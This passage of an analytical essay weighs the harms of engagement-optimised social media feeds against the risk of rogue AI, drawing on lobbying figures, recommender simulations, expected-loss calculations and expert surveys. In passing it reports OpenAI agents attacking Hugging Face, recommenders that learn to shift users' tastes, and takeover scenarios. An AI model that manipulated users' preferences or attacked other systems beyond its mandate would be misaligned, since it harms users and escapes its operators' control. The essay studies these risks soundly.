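American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Between July and September 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, Meta spent $5.1 million and Anthropic at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same months of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The two AI laboratories spend far more on lobbying than they did in 2023, but Meta still spends about 60% more than both combined.

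The gap was wider over all of 2025, when Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent just under $3 million, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which relays an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform. If lobbying has kept Congress from regulating feeds, the companies that own feeds paid for much more of it than the laboratories that warn about rogue AI did.

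These totals can depend on which accounting method a company chooses. The filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia for the third quarter of 2026 add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counts about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of another method. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a spending total also doesn't show which side a company took on a bill or whether it got its way.

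Meta spent $7.1 million in the first three months of 2026, Fortune (2026) reports. The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts against the company can't explain most of that spending, because they came only a week before the quarter ended. Yet Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) links the industry's spending that quarter to its defeats in court.

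The subjects companies list are a little more informative. At the end of 2025, Meta lobbied on children's online safety, AI regulation and AI chip exports, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). OpenAI's list for the third quarter of 2026 includes cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight and copyright. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says AI companies are trying to prevent tougher regulation and shape the rules for testing advanced models. So they are lobbying over rules on the same dangers that, on the cynical account, they use as a diversion.

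Many technology companies have also supported a federal ban on state AI laws. Minkin, writing for Issue One, found that eight of the largest technology companies spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress was considering such a ban. The proposal failed. A broad ban could have blocked SB 53, SB 243 and the RAISE Act, so people who fear rogue AI and people who fear manipulative chatbots had the same reason to oppose it.

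#### Laboratories, platforms and companies that are both

The charge of distraction makes most sense against a company that warns about rogue AI and also earns money from a feed. Anthropic has no feed to protect, though warnings about the future could still draw attention away from complaints about copyright or privacy. OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT, which gives it more to protect than it had in 2023. Meta and Google own large feeds and build advanced models, and their lobbying totals combine the two businesses.

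Elon Musk is perhaps the closest match. In March 2023, while he owned Twitter, he signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and founded his own AI company, xAI. But he had warned about AI for years before he bought Twitter, so he can't have started in order to protect its feed.

A message in which an executive proposed talking about extinction to delay a rule on feeds would be far stronger evidence for the charge than any lobbying total. Reuters obtained similar evidence of motive on scam advertisements, in documents that record how much revenue Meta was willing to give up.

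## How do the two dangers compare in cause, scale and reversibility?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. He thinks social media feeds already have the flaw he fears, because they are optimized for a proxy objective. If he is right, a feed is an early misaligned AI, and the two dangers have the same cause. Quanta Magazine (2020) similarly presented YouTube as a sign that misaligned AI had arrived far sooner than expected. However, later audits found little evidence that YouTube's recommendations lead typical viewers to extreme videos.

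### How a feed could change its users

In a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell said that the way to get the most clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone more likely to click on whatever comes next. In his book *Human Compatible*, he writes that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, so a feed designed to maximize clicks could get more of them by making users' views more extreme.

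An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. A user sees 100 videos a day. She clicks on 10% of cookery videos, which she already likes, and on 6% of angry political videos. After ten days of seeing only political videos, her tastes change and she clicks on 20% of them. Over 30 days, showing her only cookery would bring 300 clicks (30 × 10), and showing her only politics would bring 460 (10 × 6 + 20 × 20). A system that maximises only the next click will keep showing her cookery, while one that maximises clicks over the month will show her politics, which has the higher total after day 14.

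The software would not have to understand any of this. Russell says that a feed does not know human beings exist and treats each person as a history of clicks. He believes the companies did not intend to polarise anyone, but that the revenue from a successful algorithm pressures them not to change it.

It is unclear how many feeds plan ahead in this way. X's published formula scores each post by the responses it is likely to get, which is closer to maximising the next click. But companies run long experiments and keep the versions that bring users back, so they could select a feed that changes people even if the software doesn't plan.

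### What the simulations found

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022), which Russell co-authored, tested the idea on simulated users. It represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. The closer an item was to that direction, the more the user engaged with it. Tastes drifted towards whatever the user expected to see more of. Users also chose more predictably when their tastes lay in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could gain by moving them there.

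The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. A third also aimed for long-term engagement but lost points for shifting users' tastes in ways the researchers had not marked as safe. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had been shown random items.

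| Recommender's target | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but users gained nothing from the items they chose, judged by their original tastes. A company that looked only at engagement would have ranked the long-term recommender best of the three. The short-term recommender also changed people's tastes, though less, so the problem can occur without planning ahead, but planning makes it worse.

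The penalty largely fixed this, but it cut the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. The paper describes the loss as slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably consider it significant.

A person's original tastes are also an imperfect standard. Someone who comes to love opera after a feed suggests it may be glad their tastes changed. Carroll and his colleagues accept this, and intend their measures to flag changes that deserve a closer look.

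Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulation in which a standard trial-and-error algorithm learned to shift users' tastes in media. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a mathematical model in which users come to prefer a narrower range of items when an algorithm recommends certain items aggressively.

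These results show that the mechanism is possible, but they depend on the researchers' assumptions about how tastes change. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

### What happens on real platforms

If a company found that its users had become more predictable, it could not conclude that it had changed them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes changes in what users want from changes in who the users are. Suppose 50 people with extreme views click on 20% of posts and 50 moderates click on 10%, for an average of 15%. If angry posts drive away 40 of the moderates, the average rises to about 18%, although nobody's tastes have changed.

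Another, simpler explanation for extreme posts is that people click on them. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people but doubts that current ones do. Changing someone's behaviour is hard, so it would probably gain far fewer clicks than showing people what they already like. One reader replied that Facebook, in choosing which notifications to send, had experimented with a learning method that can plan ahead. That makes Russell's mechanism more plausible, but it is not evidence that the notifications changed anyone's tastes.

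A recent field experiment shows how easily researchers could mistake discovery for change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's attempt to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

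The researchers think the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The campaign revealed this taste, and the algorithm then recommended more such videos. On this account, the algorithm learned users' preferences without changing them. The researchers describe the result as a better match between people and videos, though users who keep watching when they meant to be asleep might disagree.

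Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that supports the first half of Russell's argument, that engagement is a poor proxy. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. X was more likely to amplify a post into a user's For You feed if it conflicted with that user's values, because people often respond to what annoys them. The finding seems somewhat at odds with the second half of the argument, because these users had kept values that their feeds did not reflect.

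The seven-week experiment on X comes closest to showing real change in users, because the ranked feed made some people's opinions more conservative, but it did not test whether those people became easier to predict. A platform could test this by randomly giving some users a feed trained to get the next click and others a feed trained to get clicks over several months. It would then show everyone the same posts and check whether the second group's responses were easier to predict. Russell says only the companies have access to the data that might settle the question.

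### Is the fault in the software or in the business?

The main objection to calling a feed misaligned is that it may do exactly what its owner wants. Franklin (2022) says in a set of slides that these algorithms do what their designers built them to do, which is make money by increasing the time people spend online. If so, the conflict is between the company and its users, and an algorithm that carried out the company's wishes perfectly would make it worse.

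*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. The paper gives social networks that increase polarisation as an example of a failure of social alignment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face failed at both kinds of alignment, because OpenAI did not want the attack either.

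How a company responds to a proposed improvement helps show which diagnosis is right. If the change would serve users better without reducing revenue, and the company adopts it once somebody points it out, the fault was technical. The fault is a conflict of interest if the company understands the change but rejects it because it would lose money. Feeds seem to have both faults. X could probably rank hostile posts lower at little cost, judging by the experiment by Piccardi and his colleagues, but a daily time limit directly reduces how many advertisements a company can show.

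#### Remedies for a bad proxy

If the proxy is at fault, engineers need a better one. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) presents controls that let people set how much weight their feed gives to different values. A model scores posts for the values they express, and the feed ranks them using the user's weights. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from their existing ones. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of 715 users, warns that such a feed could echo a person's own tastes. People might also be happier with the feed but spend just as long scrolling.

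Vendrov and Nixon suggest better ways for machines to learn from careful human feedback, and interfaces that let people say more about what they want. They also want regulation, press criticism and the choices of users and employees to give companies stronger incentives to use such tools. Carroll's penalty shows why incentives are needed, since a company could have the method and still decide that it reduces engagement too much.

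The bedtime campaign shows a risk of these remedies. The platform briefly changed what people saw, and their responses then changed the algorithm. Companies therefore need to keep measuring after a campaign ends, using a control group that never saw it.

#### Remedies for a conflict of interest

If the business is at fault, someone has to change what the company gains or is allowed to do. Korinek and Balwit call for governments to enforce existing norms on AI developers and operators and to design new ones for AI systems. Meta's settlement with the states is a remedy of this kind, because it limits teenagers' use even though Meta would earn more without the limits.

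A different business model could also help. *AI and Social Media* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2025) models a platform that chooses between subscriptions and targeted advertising. Competition between political parties can push the platform towards advertising, which makes voters more polarised, and the parties then move further apart. When one party dominates, the platform earns more from subscriptions. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a platform may not move away from advertising by itself. Subscriptions also cause problems when people forget to cancel them.

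Rogue AI needs both kinds of remedy too. OpenAI had good reason to stop its agents from attacking other companies, so better training and security serve its own interests. But developers also face a conflict of interest much like the one behind feeds, because a developer that spends months on safety lets a rival move ahead, while everyone shares the danger if the work is not done.

### A comparison in hours of life

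The two dangers share a cause but needn't be equally large. One way to compare them is to count the hours of life lost to each. All the inputs here are invented, though the figure of 30 minutes a day is between the 22 minutes that time limits saved in Allcott and colleagues' experiment and the 48 minutes they estimated with their model.

Suppose three billion people each lose 30 unwanted minutes a day to feeds. Over a decade:

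*3 billion × 0.5 hours × 3,650 days ≈ 5.5 trillion hours*

Now suppose that an AI catastrophe kills all eight billion people, and that each would otherwise have lived another 40 years:

*8 billion × 40 years × 8,766 hours ≈ 2,800 trillion hours*

The catastrophe would be about 500 times as bad, but it may never happen, whereas in this example people lose the time to feeds for certain. The expected losses are equal when:

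*probability of catastrophe = hours lost to feeds / hours lost in the catastrophe ≈ 5.5 / 2,800 ≈ 0.2%*

The expected loss from rogue AI is larger than the loss from feeds once the chance of such a catastrophe is above 0.2% per decade.

This treats an unwanted hour on a phone as equal to an hour of death, which greatly overstates the harm of feeds, since people scrolling are alive and may be mildly entertained. If an unwanted hour counts as a tenth of an hour of life lost, the break-even probability falls to 0.02%. The table shows how other choices affect it.

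| Assumption | Break-even probability per decade |
|---|---|
| The original example | 0.2% |
| An unwanted hour counts as a tenth of an hour of life | 0.02% |
| Only 16 waking hours a day count as life lost | 0.3% |
| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 2% |

The example also leaves out illness, money lost to scams, and everything that people gain from feeds. It compares feeds with only the worst outcome of rogue AI and omits smaller disasters. It is useful for showing which disagreements matter. Doubling the number of unwanted minutes only doubles the break-even probability, while people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

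### How likely is a catastrophe?

In the largest recent survey, specialists gave high estimates, but for a much broader kind of catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts between September and November 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

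On average, the experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The estimate fell to 9% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, whether people misused it or it acted on its own, the estimates were 21.5% and 12%.

These figures are far above 0.2%, but they refer to catastrophes that could fall far short of killing everyone on Earth. In the study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. A single very expensive cyberattack could qualify. Feeds might too, if lost wellbeing counted as a financial loss and were added up over several years. Allcott and his colleagues put America's yearly loss of wellbeing from self-control problems at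 $20.3 billion, which comes to just over $100 billion in five years.

The experts may also be unusually worried. Some volunteered for the study, and they rated the severity of risks only in their own fields. Saeri and his co-authors acknowledge that specialists often think extreme outcomes are much more likely than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

Participants in a forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Spread evenly over the remaining decades, that is about 0.4% per decade, twice the 0.2% break-even figure in the original example. An estimate ten times lower would be 0.04%, which is below 0.2% but above 0.02%. Someone who accepts the lower estimate therefore has to decide how bad an unwanted hour is before judging which expected loss is larger.

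The study has no category for feeds that hold people's attention. The closest categories are overreliance on AI, loss of human agency, and the loss of a shared sense of reality, which includes "filter bubbles". Of the experts, 21.6% put the loss of shared reality among the three risks that worried them most, the same share as chose dangerous capabilities.

### Should a small probability count?

Huw Price thinks much lower probabilities would deserve attention. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) defends the rule he and Connelly invoked against *Nature*, that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they test many patients with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test.

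Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests the risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in 10 million.

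Even if the chance of rogue AI killing all eight billion people were one in 10 million, the expected number of deaths would be 800. At 0.2%, it would be 16 million. It is therefore hard to dismiss the danger merely because it will probably never happen.

One objection is that nobody knows the probability. Price replies that risk managers often must use rough estimates from experts, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair reply to people who want to ignore the danger until they have a precise figure. It doesn't help much with dividing a budget between rogue AI and feeds, because the expected loss is 100 times larger if the probability is 2% than if it is 0.02%.

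The other objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could demand unlimited resources by describing a terrible enough disaster. If a stranger threatens to destroy a trillion worlds unless you give him your wallet, even a minute chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify handing it over. Price accepts the point in general but says it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. His answer depends on those experts being roughly right. He is most convincing when he argues that people who want to set the danger aside bear the burden of proof, because his principle gives a reason to investigate a risk but does not establish how much to spend on it.

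### What people can undo

In the expected-loss figures, an hour lost to a feed counts the same as an hour lost to extinction. One reason to give extinction more weight is that nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or correct it. People can't get back an evening of scrolling, but a country can ban autoplay, see what happens and change the law again.

The difference in reversibility is smaller for lesser events. People regained control of OpenAI's agents within days, while a teenager's suicide after years of compulsive use cannot be reversed. Changes in taste can also hide the damage. If a feed gradually makes someone care more about political quarrels than about her friends, she may later tell a survey that she is happy with it.

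Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Some philosophers conclude that reducing the risk is worth almost any present sacrifice, because there could be so many of those people. David Thorstad challenges this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has a value *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction. If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and later risks stay the same:

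*gain = f × v*

Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only as much as one century, however high the risk is. A higher risk means there is more to prevent now, but it also makes humanity less likely to survive later centuries, and the two effects cancel out.

The gain would be much larger if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk will later fall to almost nothing, perhaps because people learn to control advanced AI. Thorstad doubts that the evidence for this is good enough. He has also argued that predictions of AI improving itself ever faster rest on weakly supported assumptions about growth, which is a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe. His model is a reason not to multiply the 2,800 trillion hours by trillions of possible descendants, but it does not change that figure, which covers only people alive today.

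### Who bears the losses?

Totals also don't show how unequally people suffer. If three billion people each lost 30 minutes a day, the total would be the same as if 5% of them lost ten hours a day and the rest lost nothing. The second case is surely worse, because 150 million people would have little waking time left. Extinction would spread harm more evenly, but it would also kill people who had never used AI or gained anything from it.

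In both cases, the people at risk have little power to reduce that risk. The experts in the Delphi study rated AI's users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing them to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert compared this with social media, where individuals share false information but platforms are the best place to intervene.

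### Could small harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies AI, questions the assumption made so far that feeds and catastrophe are separate. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, in which AI gradually weakens society through many connected harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and loss of trust. Eventually society collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

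In simplified form:

*chance of collapse = chance of a severe shock × chance that society fails to recover*

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a severe shock is 1% per decade. If years of manipulation and distrust triple the chance of failing to recover, from 5% to 15%, the chance of collapse rises from 0.05% to 0.15%. If a collapse were as bad as extinction, that increase would add 2.8 trillion hours to the expected loss from feeds, about 1.5 times the loss from unwanted scrolling.

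This argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about social media feeds, but experiments on whether feed ranking makes people more hostile to each other have had mixed results. The theory is also hard to test because it counts almost any social problem as a possible contributor to a disaster. Researchers would need to predict specific signs of weakness, such as slower compliance with emergency warnings where trust has fallen, and then look for them after real floods or cyberattacks.

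### How much would action help?

The better danger to work on is the one where an extra dollar or hour of work would prevent more loss, and that may be the smaller danger. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first would cut unwanted time on feeds by 10%, saving 0.55 trillion hours over a decade. The second would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99%, saving an expected 0.28 trillion hours of life. The first saves more hours, even though a 1% chance of extinction has about five times the expected loss of feeds. But if an unwanted hour counts as a tenth of an hour of life, the first saves the equivalent of only 0.055 trillion hours, and the second is better.

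The first programme would be much easier to check. Researchers can measure screen time before and after a law takes effect, and they can see whether people move to other apps, as many who quit Facebook did. Nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. Developers can count how often their agents break rules in tests, but they have to use their judgement to estimate how much a drop in violations would reduce that chance.

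Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which precautions would work or what they would cost. The fall from 17% to 9% for misalignment suggests the experts expect precautions to help, but each may have had different precautions in mind. The risks with the highest starting scores could also fall the furthest, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to where money would do the most good.
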